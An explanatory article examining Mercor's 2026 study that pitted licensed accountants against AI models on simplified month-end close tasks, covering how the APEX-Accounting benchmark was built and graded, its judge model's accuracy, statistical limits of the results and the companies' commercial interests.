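# Mercor's October 2026 study comparing AI models with certified public accountants

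## What kind of accounting work was tested, and who ran the test?

On 1 October 2026 Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies AI developers with expert-made training data and tests, published a study comparing certified public accountants (CPAs) with AI models on ordinary bookkeeping. Twelve CPAs and several models did the same four tasks. The CPAs averaged about 37%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on every attempt. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes each task as a realistic month-end close scenario in which the accountant had to search a company's working files for the right numbers, do the arithmetic and hand in a table of results. All four were simplified versions of tasks in APEX-Accounting, a larger and harder test that Mercor built with the finance-software company Ramp and released in July.

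The month-end close, in which accountants check, correct and complete a company's books for the month, is a narrow part of accounting. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, the US government's profile of the occupation, also covers preparing tax returns, inspecting other companies' accounts, looking for fraud and advising managers on costs. According to *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), even the full benchmark covers only bookkeeping and the close. The benchmark leaves out tax work, auditing and consolidation, which means combining the accounts of related companies into one set.

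### One company's September

An invented company shows what the work involves. A small coffee roaster sells beans to cafés and closes its September books in the first days of October. Its accountant starts with cash. The ledger, the company's own running record of its transactions, puts the bank balance at $48,200 on 30 September. The bank statement for the same day shows $47,060. A reconciliation compares two records of the same money and explains every difference, and here the explanation looks like this:

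| | Company's ledger | Bank statement |
|---|---|---|
| Balance on 30 September | $48,200 | $47,060 |
| Customer's payment that the bank has not yet credited | | + $2,000 |
| Cheque that a supplier has not yet cashed | | − $900 |
| Bank fee missing from the ledger | − $40 | |
| Corrected balance | $48,160 | $48,160 |

The $1,140 gap is what remains after three differences partly cancel, so no single missing item accounts for it. The customer's payment and the supplier's cheque are timing differences that will clear by themselves in October. The fee is missing from the books, so the accountant adds it with a journal entry, a dated record of a transaction that changes at least two accounts by matching amounts. This entry adds $40 to bank charges and takes $40 off cash.

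The roaster used electricity throughout September, but the utility will not send its bill until the middle of October. Under the accounting method that US companies normally follow, a cost belongs to the month in which the company used what it bought, regardless of when it pays. So the accountant reads the meter, estimates the cost at $1,300 and books an accrual, which is an entry that records income or cost in the period it belongs to, before cash moves. The entry adds $1,300 to both electricity expense and the amount the company owes. When the company pays the bill in October, the payment cancels the debt and, if the estimate was right, adds nothing to October's costs.

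Insurance works the opposite way, because the company pays first. It paid $6,000 on 1 July for a year's cover, so it records an expense of $500 each month. The accountant keeps a schedule, a small supporting table, which shows $4,500 of unused cover at the end of September.

The last task is to compare spending with the budget. The company budgeted $20,000 for September to roast 4,000 kg of beans at $5 a kilogram. It actually roasted 4,200 kg at $5.50, for $23,100. Of the $3,100 overrun, $1,000 comes from the extra 200 kg at the planned price and $2,100 from paying 50 cents more for every kilogram. The owners will want to see these amounts separately because only the first reflects good news, which is that the company sold more coffee.

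These jobs depend on one another. Suppose September's electricity budget was $1,250 and the accountant forgets to accrue the $1,300 bill, which has not arrived yet. September's profit will be $1,300 too high and October's $1,300 too low, and the budget comparison will show electricity $1,250 under budget when it was actually $50 over.

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) sort the full benchmark's tasks into four categories: reconciliation, data entry (posting journal entries, bills and invoices), schedules and accruals, and variance analysis (comparing actual figures with a budget or an earlier period). These categories closely match the roaster's September. The researchers write that this kind of work fills most of a bookkeeper's or staff accountant's job.

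### What the licence certifies, and what "junior" means

A CPA holds a licence from a US state's board of accountancy. According to NASBA, the national association of those boards, candidates need an approved education, a pass in the national CPA exam and a set amount of general accounting experience. *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility* (Liger-Burton, 2025) sets out three model routes, all of which include the exam: a graduate degree in accounting and one year's experience, a bachelor's degree with 30 extra credit hours and one year's experience, or, since 2025, a bachelor's degree and two years' experience. Each state has to write the 2025 route into its own law before anyone there can use it.

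Only CPAs may carry out audits and similar assurance work, on which investors and lenders rely, according to *For the Public*, a guide from the Greater Washington Society of CPAs. But a company does not need a CPA to close its monthly books, and the experience that the boards require for a licence is general. Somebody could hold the licence after years of audit or tax work and have closed very few sets of books. Readers can reasonably infer from the words "licensed CPA" that the people in the study knew the rules of accounting, but not how often they had closed a company's monthly books.

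Accounting job titles are less strictly defined than the CPA licence. A junior accountant, often called a staff accountant, does routine reconciliations, journal entries and schedules under supervision. A senior accountant handles more complex items and reviews the staff accountants' work. AccountingTools' *Senior accountant job description* puts the senior just below the assistant controller, who is one step below the controller, the head of the accounting department. The outsourcing firm Bold Business describes an accounting manager as someone who supervises the team, runs the close, reviews other people's reconciliations and entries, and does some hands-on work. If the coffee roaster were large enough to employ all of them, the junior would reconcile the bank statement and draft the electricity accrual, the senior would check whether $1,300 was a sensible estimate, and the manager would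 explain the higher cost of beans to the owners.

Barton calls the study's participants junior accountants, but they averaged about five and a half years of experience and all held a CPA licence. Fourlane, an accounting-software consultancy, gives three to seven years as typical for a senior accountant, and describes the CPA as common at that grade but optional for staff accountants. No official scale exists, so "junior" is not exactly wrong, but it wrongly suggests recent graduates.

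### Benchmarks, agents, rubrics and baselines

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way, so that researchers can compare models with each other and across years. Many benchmarks ask a question and grade the reply. APEX-Accounting instead tests models as agents, which work in steps, opening files and using tools until they give an answer.

A single right-or-wrong verdict isn't enough to mark an accounting task, so the experts who write each task also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that are each marked pass or fail. For the coffee roaster, one criterion might require a corrected cash balance of $48,160 and another an electricity accrual of $1,300. An answer that meets six of eight criteria scores 75%. The rubrics in APEX-Accounting cover only the final answer, so sound working earns no credit if the figure it produces is wrong.

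A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test as a model. Without one, a model's 55% is hard to interpret, because it could be a poor result on work that professionals do almost perfectly, or better than most professionals could manage. Barton also wants to understand why benchmark scores have risen so much over the last few years while AI seems to have added little, if anything, to productivity growth in US economic statistics. One way to investigate this is to measure how people do on the tasks that models now do very well.

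### Mercor and its interests

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists and pairs them with AI laboratories that need human judgement to train their models, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. The specialists work as contractors. A typical assignment is to judge an AI system's financial memo or legal brief against a detailed rubric, according to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. Mercor told Angelo that it had hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Foody (2026), the company's co-founder, puts its network at more than five million experts in a post titled *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, though presumably most of them have not done much paid work.

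Mercor's customers are mainly the companies whose models it tests. It took in $614 million of gross revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products run. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* takes these figures from financial documents and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the top customers. Contractors reportedly receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*.

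On 10 November 2026, about six weeks after the study came out, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. It used an undisclosed part of the round to buy shares from employees. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor wants to expand beyond AI laboratories to companies in every industry. For each of these customers, it builds a private benchmark from the company's own work and standards, which is the starting point for further training of the model.

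Mercor has a commercial interest both in hard benchmarks and in the progress of models. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* brings together its public leaderboards for software engineering, law, consulting, medicine and accounting. A low score on one of them helps Mercor sell the training data that might raise it. But laboratories will keep paying for the data only if their models improve, and other companies will pay for help with AI agents only if they believe that agents can do real work. Foody's post makes that case by saying that every job in the economy will need its own agents. A study in which a model beats licensed accountants therefore helps to sell agents. Anthropic, whose model scored 100%, is one of Mercor's largest customers.

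None of this is evidence that anyone manipulated the numbers. The interests involved do not all favor the same result, and Barton is more careful than a salesman would be, writing that the results do not make accountants replaceable and that Mercor considered not publishing them for fear of misinterpretation. Still, Mercor hired the accountants, picked the tasks and decided how to score them. If its interests influenced the study, they most likely did so through those choices, which deserve more scrutiny than the arithmetic.

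### Ramp

Ramp, Mercor's partner on the full benchmark, sells corporate cards and software for expenses, bill payments and accounting. Ramp says 85,000 businesses use it, and it raised money in October 2026 at a valuation of $60 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *More countries coming very soon*. In 2026 it also launched Stack, a platform whose AI agents reconcile accounts, update schedules, post journal entries and analyse variances for accounting firms. These tasks nearly match the benchmark's task categories because APEX-Accounting builds on the evaluation system that Ramp developed while making Stack, as Kern and colleagues explain. Two of the eleven people who signed the benchmark's technical paper work at Ramp, and another is Foody, Mercor's chief executive.

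Ramp's interest in the results is clearer than Mercor's. *The question every accountant should ask*, Ramp's announcement of Stack, argues that a raw model is not enough for accounting work and reports that Stack outperformed every general-purpose model on a benchmark of more than 200 tasks. A Ramp spokesperson similarly told the trade publication CFO Dive that general-purpose models cannot match Stack's accuracy or leave records that an auditor could check. General-purpose models' low scores on APEX-Accounting support that sales pitch, but one model's perfect score on simplified versions of the same tasks is less favorable to Ramp.

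## What did the study do, and what did it find?

Mercor designed the study to measure how much better or faster accountants work when they can use AI. Such studies usually compare how people with and without a model perform on the same tasks. But the models scored perfectly on their own, and Barton writes that this left no room to measure an improvement. The published results therefore compare accountants working without AI to the models working alone.

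Accountants averaged 37%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but an improvement with Claude's help would have been hard to interpret. Suppose that accountants with access to Claude had averaged 95%. They could have done so by giving Claude the task and copying out the table it produced, in which case the extra 58 points would mostly measure Claude's ability. Even a highly skilled accountant could not have improved on an answer that already met every criterion. Harder tasks would have been more useful. If Claude alone scored 60% and an accountant with Claude scored 80%, the accountant's judgement would clearly be adding something.

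Results for accountants using AI might still have been worth reporting. If that group had scored below 100%, some accountants must have overruled correct answers or used the model badly, and firms buying such a system would want to know how often that happens. Barton's post gives no such results. Its charts label the participants "accountants without AI", which might mean that Mercor also collected attempts with AI, or might just be a clear label.

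### The conditions

The post reports the twelve participants' experience only as an average, about five and a half years, so they could all have similar experience or be a mix of near-beginners and veterans.

In a task like the coffee roaster's cash reconciliation, they would have had to find the right bank statement and ledger before they could compare the two balances. According to Benchek and colleagues, an average task in the full benchmark depends on seven or eight files, and the instructions usually don't name them. Barton calls the study tasks simplified but doesn't list what Mercor removed. The tasks evidently still required searching for files.

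The post summarises a longer paper and omits several conditions that affect how well people do. It gives no time limit, so a reader cannot tell whether an accountant who stopped after two hours had finished, given up or run out of time. It also omits the accountants' pay. An accountant on a flat fee earns more per hour by finishing quickly, one on an hourly rate has no reason to rush, and a bonus for accuracy gives either one a reason to check the table again. The post doesn't include the number of human attempts either. Twelve people doing four tasks once each would make 48 attempts, but fewer of those would be without AI if Mercor had some of the people use a model.

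For reasons like these, some researchers avoid human baselines altogether. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests how well AI agents build financial spreadsheets, has no human pass rate. Its designers argue that the rate would depend on how experienced the people are, how much time they get and whether anyone reviews their work before grading, and that there is no standard for these conditions. This seems too strict to me as a general rule, since a human score is still informative when the conditions are known.

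In *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei and colleagues ask researchers to run human baselines more carefully and report them more fully, and they provide a checklist for doing so. Mercor's 37% is a baseline for these accountants under these conditions, and different pay, time or supervision could have changed it.

### Accuracy and time

| | Accountants without AI | Claude Opus 5 |
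|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | about 37% | 100% |
| Range of accuracy | 0% to about 90% | 100% on every attempt |
| Time per attempt | mostly 30 to 180 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| Number of attempts | not in the post | 20 |

Accuracy appears to be the share of a task's rubric criteria that an answer met. The accountants' 37% therefore means that the average attempt met three or four criteria out of ten, not that they got 37% of the tasks right. The best attempts reached about 90%, so no accountant working without AI handed in a completely correct table. The range seems to describe single attempts, so an accountant who scored 0% on one task may have done much better on another.

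Claude made 20 attempts, or five per task if Mercor divided them evenly. Its perfect record is also evidence about how the answers were marked. In the full benchmark, a judge model (an AI model) decides whether an answer meets each criterion. When Benchek and colleagues compared it with human experts, it wrongly rejected about 2.6% of the criteria that answers had met. At that rate, 20 correct answers with ten criteria each would all be marked correct only about once in 200 tries. These errors probably cluster on unclear criteria, which makes a perfect record less surprising than that. Still, either people graded the answers or the study's tables were easier to mark than the full benchmark's answers, which include written explanations as well as figures.

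At 30 to 180 minutes a task, an accountant would need two to twelve hours for all four, while Claude would need less than 40 minutes. Barton writes that the frontier models, the most capable ones available, were faster and more accurate than the best accountant in the study. They also cost far less per criterion met.

### Two years of models on the same tasks

Mercor also ran older and cheaper models on the study tasks, and Barton plots their scores by release date. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in mid-2024, scored close to 0%. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, passed the accountants' average in spring 2025. GPT-5 came out that August and scored about 69%. Opus 5 and other recent frontier models score at or near 100%.

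Every model did the same four tasks, so their scores can be compared directly, unlike those in many charts of AI progress, which compare old models on old tests with new models on new ones. A model might still have seen a test's answers during training, but Benchek and colleagues write that every document in the full benchmark is new and that Mercor checked the documents against public sources. Mercor did publish one of the benchmark's invented companies, with ten tasks, but GPT-5 was almost a year old when the benchmark came out, so leaked answers can't explain the climb from near zero to 69%. This is a little less certain for the newest models, because the post does not identify which companies the study tasks came from.

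The harness, which is the software that gives an agent its tools, limits and instructions, may also have distorted the results. The post doesn't describe it. If Mercor ran every model in one harness designed for the models of 2026, GPT-4o may have scored near zero partly because it struggled to operate the tools, regardless of how much accounting it knew.

The climb may also look steeper than the improvement behind it. The tasks contain requirements that build on one another, so one overlooked number can spoil many of the answers. Suppose a figure comes out right only if the model gets ten steps in a row right, and that mistakes at each step are independent:

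| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the final figure right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 35% |
| 96% | 66% |
| 99.5% | 95% |

In this example, a model that cuts its errors from one step in 10 to one in 25 moves from roughly the accountants' average to roughly GPT-5's score. The coffee roaster's owners need the final figure, so the steep climb is the one that matters to them. But the chart doesn't show that models became twice as good at accounting between spring and August 2025.

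At the top, the chart instead hides differences between models. On Mercor's leaderboard for APEX-Agents, a test of investment banking, law and consulting work, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% and Opus 5 scores 65.8%, but on the study's tasks Opus 5.5 could at best have tied Opus 5.

Some budget models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, still score below the accountants. One is Qwen3.5-122B, which is newer than o3. Benchek and colleagues report that a larger model from the same family, Qwen3.5-397B, came last of nine on the full benchmark with 24.4%, so the weak result on the study tasks is probably not a fluke. A firm that chooses a small model to save money, or to keep clients' data on its own computers, is unlikely to match Claude's results.

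### How much 20 perfect attempts can support

Suppose that Opus 5 fails a fraction *f* of its attempts at tasks like these, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of 20 successes in a row is then (1 − *f*)²⁰. With a failure rate of 5%, that chance is 36%, so a perfect record would be unremarkable. With a failure rate of 10% it is 12%. The usual 95% interval extends to the failure rate at which the chance drops to 2.5%:

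(1 − *f*)²⁰ = 0.025, which gives *f* ≈ 0.17.

So even on the most generous assumptions, a model that fails about one attempt in six could still get 20 out of 20. Failing that often would be a serious problem for a company that closes its books every month.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the 20 attempts repeat only four tasks, and success on the full benchmark depended strongly on the task. Benchek and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, got 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight of its runs, although no model got more than 21.5% of the tasks fully right at least once in eight runs. If GPT-5.6-Sol had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its chance of success could have been no higher than about 3% per run, and the chance of eight successes in a row on any given task would have been less than one in a trillion. Evidently it could do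 a few of the tasks reliably but rarely succeeded on most of them.

Claude's fifth success on a task therefore adds little to what the first four showed about other tasks. For predicting how it would do on new tasks, the result is closer to four successes out of four than 20 out of 20. The same calculation with 4 in place of 20 gives an upper limit of about 60% for the share of new tasks that Claude might fail, though the true share for similar tasks could well be close to zero. But the calculation treats the four tasks as a random sample of month-end work, when Mercor chose and simplified them. The near-perfect scores of other frontier models make it less likely that Opus 5 was lucky on these tasks, but those scores come from the same four tasks.

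Benchek and colleagues deal with this problem in the full benchmark by resampling whole tasks to calculate their intervals. That works well with 160 tasks, but with four tasks that all scored 100%, every resample would also score 100% and the interval would have no width.

The accountants' average is also uncertain, because it comes from twelve people whose results varied a lot. The post does not include each person's average, so the interval around 37% can only be estimated. If every accountant had averaged either 0% or 90%, the widest spread that fits the reported range, the 95% interval would run from about 8% to 66%. With a more ordinary standard deviation of 25 points between accountants, it would run from about 21% to 53%. Chance in who took part is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between 37% and 100%. The date at which models overtook accountants is less certain, because another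 twelve CPAs might have averaged 30% or 45%, and o3 might then have beaten them by a wider margin or not at all. These intervals account only for chance, not for an unrepresentative group, and Mercor does not explain in the post how it found its participants.

### "CPAs" or "junior accountants"?

Mercor's web page describes the same twelve people as both CPAs and junior accountants. The page's title, which appears in browser tabs and search results, is "AI vs. Accountants: Frontier Models Outscore CPAs". The headline on the page is "AI Now Outperforms Junior Accountants".

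Readers who see only the title will probably picture an experienced professional, while the headline makes Claude's win sound less impressive. *Three Rules for Junior Accountants Competing With AI* (Orekoff, 2026) lists junior accountants' usual work as reconciliation, categorisation, document collection and tax preparation. The study's tasks match the bookkeeping part of that list, so "junior" is a better description of the tasks than of the accountants who did them.

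Whether the participants are called junior or mid-level also affects how their 37% compares with expectations. Barton reports that the experts who wrote the tasks expected an average of 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. The participants scored 7 points above the expectation for juniors but 18 points below the one for mid-level accountants, which is the level their experience suggests.

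## How are such tasks built and graded?

The experts who made those predictions knew what was hidden in the files, but Barton says little about how they wrote the tasks. The study's tasks come from the full benchmark, which Benchek and colleagues describe in much more detail.

### Ten companies with planted errors

Forty-two accounting experts built the benchmark. Their median experience was 11 years, twice the average of the accountants in the study, and just over half had worked at one of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They invented ten companies, with about 14 experts working on each. Mercor calls each company, with its accounting records and files, a "world", and each world contains 16 tasks.

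Each world's records stop at the end of a month, with the close still unfinished. Each company has its own legal form, chart of accounts, way of earning money and balances carried over from earlier periods. The 16 tasks in a world draw on an average of about 73 different files (range 52 to 166), mostly spreadsheets and PDFs.

Mercor built each world in four stages. It first gave each company a profile, working with Ramp so that the ten would differ in size, industry and location. The team then wrote a detailed specification that described every file and task, including the traps each task was meant to catch. The specification also included a trap register, which listed every contradiction the team planted in the files. Next, the team reworked a single document until its formatting and style looked real, and used it to write a style guide for the company. Finally, it checked all the files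 against the specification and the style guide.

The coffee roaster's trap register might contain an entry about insurance. The schedule spreads the $6,000 premium over twelve months, but a letter in another folder shows that the policy lasts only ten. An accountant who relies on the schedule would record $500 for September instead of the correct $600.

Accountants presumably decided what had happened at each company and what had gone wrong, and software filled in the rows. Kern and colleagues write that accountants wrote every transaction, discrepancy and edge case, but the accountants can't have typed them all in. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, lists the files of one company, a law firm whose time records alone take up 1.6 megabytes. According to Benchek and colleagues, most of the files have synthetic contents, which experts specified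 and reviewed.

Planted contradictions make quality control harder, because an accidental contradiction looks like a deliberate one. An automated check searched each world for obvious conflicts, several experts read all the files, and three to five experts each worked through a handful of tasks to find missing data. These checks were meant to ensure that an accountant could solve every task from the files alone and that each task had only one defensible answer. Independent experts also re-solved 20 of the finished tasks.

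Because the designers planned the traps along with the tasks, nearly every task has something wrong to find. Suspecting every file therefore helps on the benchmark, but it would waste a lot of an accountant's time at a real company, where many reconciliations simply agree.

### Requests and rubrics

Each task consists of a request, the files needed to answer it, a rubric and a golden response, which is the experts' model answer and meets every criterion in the rubric. The request resembles a message from a manager. It specifies what to deliver but doesn't explain methods that a competent accountant would know. All of a company's tasks share a set of files, and about half the tasks also have a few of their own, such as a memo or a draft.

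The agent gets 91 tools for opening documents, reading mail, running code and using the accounting software. It can take up to 500 steps and use up to five million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. It has to deliver the result of every task as a written message.

| Category | What the agent has to do | Tasks | Average criteria per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | Compare two sources, find the differences, and explain or correct them | 61 | 14.6 |
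| Schedules and accruals | Prepare supporting schedules, calculate accruals and use the right balances in the close | 45 | 10.3 |
| Variance analysis | Compare actual results with a budget, an earlier period or expectations, and explain the causes | 28 | 14.5 |
| Data entry | Post or update journal entries, bills, invoices and other transactions | 26 | 16.4 |

Across all 160 tasks, the rubrics have an average of 13.7 criteria and a median of 10. A few long rubrics raise the average. Each criterion must make sense on its own, cover a single fact or judgement, and test only what was requested. For numbers, the criterion gives the correct value and, where legitimate rounding could differ, a small range around it.

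All criteria count equally, whatever the size of the mistake. In the coffee roaster's close, leaving out the $40 bank fee could lose a model as many points as leaving out the $1,300 electricity accrual. With equal weights, the experts don't have to decide how much worse one error is than another, but a score is a poor measure of how much money is in the wrong place.

### A law firm's missing $23,500

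Mercor released an eleventh company, World 9, so that outsiders could inspect the format. It is an invented Philadelphia law firm called Sterling, Marsh & Associates, which is closing its books for December 2024. Benchek and colleagues use its Task 14, a reconciliation, as their worked example.

Law firms often pay costs such as court fees on a client's behalf and recover the money later. A firm should capitalise a cost that the client will repay, which means recording it as an asset (money the client owes) rather than as an expense. Lawyers distinguish hard costs, which the firm pays to outsiders for a particular case, from soft costs, such as in-house photocopying. At Sterling, Marsh, recoverable hard costs belong in account 1300, "client cost advances", while soft costs are ordinary expenses.

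The request is to reconcile the firm's separate ledger of client cost advances with the balance in its main accounts, check that the firm has capitalised hard costs and expensed soft ones, and identify anything in the wrong place. It does not name any of the firm's 90 files.

Both records show a balance of $0.00, so comparing them cannot reveal the planted error, which is in a different account. The firm had hired contract attorneys, who are outside lawyers engaged for particular work, on a case called Whitfield, and it recorded their $23,500 in fees as an expense in account 5000. The fees should have gone to account 1300 under an authorisation in a separate addendum on cost recovery.

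Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model worked on the task for 19 turns and made 41 tool calls. It read the firm's method for handling cost advances, looked at the Whitfield settlement and found the contract attorneys' bills in the accounts. In its thirteenth turn, it raised the right question about two other cases: whether the firm had expensed bills that belonged in account 1300. It never opened the addendum. Its final answer reported that the balances agreed and the accounts needed no dollar adjustment at year-end. The only mistake it reported was a labelling error on three transactions worth $2,950.

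That answer met 11 of the 24 criteria, or 45.8%. Benchek and colleagues print two of the criteria it failed, which were to identify the Whitfield fees as a capitalisation issue and to give the total of $23,500.00. The answer therefore lost at least two points because the model did not open one document. They blame the failure mainly on an incomplete search, and secondly on reasoning, because the model treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing was missing.

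A partner who relied on this answer would have closed the year with $23,500 in the wrong account. Kern and colleagues interpret the top score on the original leaderboard, 56.4%, to mean that the model completed just over half of a professional's work. The law-firm example suggests that this is too generous, because many of the points in a reconciliation come from copying balances correctly, and the planted error may be the only part the firm needed an accountant for.

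Marking can also be stricter than a manager would be. Mercor's leaderboard page shows part of the grading of an answer to the same task. The answer passed the two criteria for reporting that each balance was $0.00 but failed the one for reporting that the difference between them was $0.00, perhaps because it left the subtraction to the reader. The request was for a reconciliation and didn't specify that line.

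### The judge model

Nine models each did 160 tasks eight times, which made grading every run by hand impractical, so Mercor uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with openly available weights, as the judge. For each criterion, the judge receives the request, the criterion and the final answer, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. It doesn't receive the golden response, so the criterion has to contain the correct figure. Mercor says the judge also penalises answers that hedge by offering several alternatives. This prevents a model from getting full credit for listing five possible totals when only one is right.

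To test the judge, Benchek and colleagues took 120 runs, 40 from each of three models, with 1,687 criteria between them. Three experts marked every criterion independently, and the majority verdict counted as the truth. The judge's verdicts compared with the experts' like this:

| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts: met** | 799 | 21 |
| **Experts: not met** | 28 | 839 |

The judge was right on 1,638 of the 1,687 criteria, or 97.1%. It accepted 28 that it should have rejected and rejected 21 that it should have accepted. These errors largely cancel out, raising an average score by about 0.4 percentage points.

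The experts also disagreed among themselves, splitting two to one on 182 criteria and agreeing unanimously on the other 1,505. The average expert therefore disagreed with the majority on about 61 criteria and matched it on 96.4%. This rate favors the experts, because each expert's own vote counted toward the majority. By this measure, the judge is at least as reliable as a single expert.

The judge agreed with the experts on 98.4% of criteria when marking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 98.0% for Claude Fable 5, but only 94.7% for GPT-5.6-Sol. Benchek and colleagues' figures suggest that the judge inflates GPT-5.6-Sol's score, although they see no sign that it does this for any one model. It gave GPT-5.6-Sol credit for about 5% more criteria than the experts thought the model had met. This would add two or three points to the model's benchmark score, although 40 runs are a small sample.

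The validation also covered only answers written by models. Accountants may write more tersely, use abbreviations or leave out obvious steps, and nobody has published a test of how well the judge marks their work. If Mercor used the judge to mark the accountants in the study, marking errors could have changed their 37% score by a few points, but could hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

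### Three ways to count success

The benchmark's main measure is Mean Criteria@3, the share of criteria met, averaged over three runs of each task. The researchers chose the three more or less at random from each model's eight runs. A run in which the model never submits an answer scores zero, while a run that fails for outside reasons, such as a system outage, doesn't count.

Two other measures give no partial credit. Pass@8 is the share of tasks a model gets fully right in at least one of eight runs, and Pass^8 is the share it gets fully right in all eight.

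Suppose three models each attempt the coffee roaster's four September tasks eight times. Model A meets eight out of ten criteria in every run of every task. Model B always gets the cash reconciliation and the insurance schedule fully right, but never meets any criteria on the electricity accrual or the cost of beans. Model C meets every criterion in four of its runs of each task and none in the other four.

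| | Mean Criteria@3 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model C | about 50% | 100% | 0% |

Model A scores highest on the main measure, though it never finishes a task. The roaster's owners might well prefer Model B, because once they knew which two jobs it could do, they could stop checking its work on them. Model C would help only if somebody could tell its good answers from its bad ones.

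Real models show a similar gap. Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria but got only 9.5% of tasks fully right in a typical run. If Mercor's study had counted only perfect answers, Claude Opus 5 would still have scored 100%, but the accountants' score would have fallen from 37% to 0%.

The judge's mistakes matter much more when a single failed criterion makes the whole task fail. If its wrong rejections were random and every task had ten criteria, even a model that was always right would score only about 13% on Pass^8. The best real score was 2.6%, so the judge's mistakes are not the main reason models do badly on this measure.

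### Work that the tasks leave out

The benchmark excludes tax, audit, consolidation, reports for outsiders such as investors, and companies that keep accounts in several currencies. The study's tasks come from the same source as the benchmark, so they can't cover this work either.

Benchek and colleagues also removed 24 candidate tasks in which the right response was to refuse or to ask for clarification, because there were few of them and they would have needed a person to reply to the agent. But accountants often ask questions. If the roaster's accountant found a $900 cheque to a supplier that nobody recognised, they should ask the owners about it before closing the month. Without such tasks, the benchmark can't measure whether an agent or an accountant knows when to ask instead of guessing. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

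### Which details apply to the study tasks?

Mercor's paper and launch post both describe a benchmark of 160 tasks, which had 2,186 criteria. By late November 2026, the leaderboard page listed 100 tasks with 1,475 criteria, still in ten worlds, and averaged scores over four runs instead of three. Mercor doesn't explain the change, and scores on the current leaderboard may not be comparable with those in the paper.

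Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, a general page about the company's tests, also lists 100 tasks, but it dates the benchmark to March 2026 and says the tasks include audit workpapers and tax treatment. The paper and the launch post both exclude audit and tax. The page may describe an earlier plan or be wrong. The paper is the better guide because it documents how Mercor built, checked and marked the tasks.

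Barton confirms only that the study tasks were set at month-end, involved searching through files, had hidden requirements and used rubric criteria. The post doesn't give the categories of the four tasks, how many files or criteria each had, or how they were marked. The averages of 13.7 criteria and seven or eight required files therefore describe the tasks that Mercor started from, and simplifying those tasks may have reduced both numbers.

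## Why did licensed accountants average only 37%?

The main explanation in Barton's post is that small mistakes lose a lot of marks, because the requirements in each task build on one another.

### One missed number

Suppose the coffee roaster's production log shows 4,000 kg of beans roasted in September, but an email in another folder mentions a further 200 kg that nobody logged. The company started the month with 5,000 kg in stock, all bought at $5.50 a kilogram, and had budgeted for 4,000 kg at $5. An accountant who misses the email would produce the figures in the last column:

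| Figure | Correct answer | Answer without the email |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid per kilogram | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Beans roasted | 4,200 kg | 4,000 kg |
| Cost of those beans | $23,100 | $22,000 |
| Overspend against the budget | $3,100 | $2,000 |
| Part of the overspend from extra volume | $1,000 | $0 |
| Part of the overspend from the higher price | $2,100 | $2,000 |
| Beans left in stock | 800 kg | 1,000 kg |
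| Value of the beans left | $4,400 | $5,500 |

With one criterion per figure, this answer scores one out of eight, or 12.5%, even though the accountant did every sum correctly and knew how to split an overspend into its causes. Examiners often give credit for the right method applied to a wrong number, but the full benchmark's rubrics give credit only for the final answer, and the study appears to have used similar ones. That is fair, since the roaster's owners would still receive seven wrong figures, but it makes the score a poor guide to how many mistakes the accountant made.

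The same effect shows up in the probabilities. Ten steps in a row at 90% accuracy each, which all succeed only about 35% of the time, would come close to the accountants' actual average. How often they really made mistakes depends on how the criteria in each task were connected:

| How the criteria depend on the steps | Accuracy per step that gives an average score of 37% |
|---|---|
| Each criterion depends on a single step of its own | 37% |
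| Ten criteria form a chain, and each needs its own step and all the earlier ones | about 81% |
| Every criterion depends on the same ten steps | about 91% |

An average of 37% could come from people who got most steps wrong or from people who got nine in ten right. The post doesn't include the rubrics, but it describes requirements that compound, which makes the first explanation unlikely.

Compounding would also help to explain why scores ranged from 0% to about 90%. The earlier in a chain somebody makes a mistake, the more marks they lose, from one at the last step to nearly all of them at the first. Large differences in ability would also produce a wide range, though. Compounding can only magnify mistakes that people make for some other reason, and Claude Opus 5 worked through the same chains without failing any criterion because of a mistake.

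### An unfamiliar company and nobody to ask

The participants had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company, and Barton acknowledges that this made the tasks harder. Somebody who had closed the roaster's books for a year might know that late batches often go missing from the log, and would check with the head roaster before calculating anything. A participant had to notice from the files alone that something was missing.

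Nobody reviewed the participants' work either, as far as the post shows. In many accounting departments a senior accountant reviews a junior's figures, and even an imperfect review helps a lot when errors compound. If a reviewer catches half the mistakes of an accountant who gets 90% of steps right, accuracy per step rises to 95%, and the chance of getting ten steps in a row right rises from 35% to 60%. Accountants who score badly alone could therefore still work in departments that produce reliable books.

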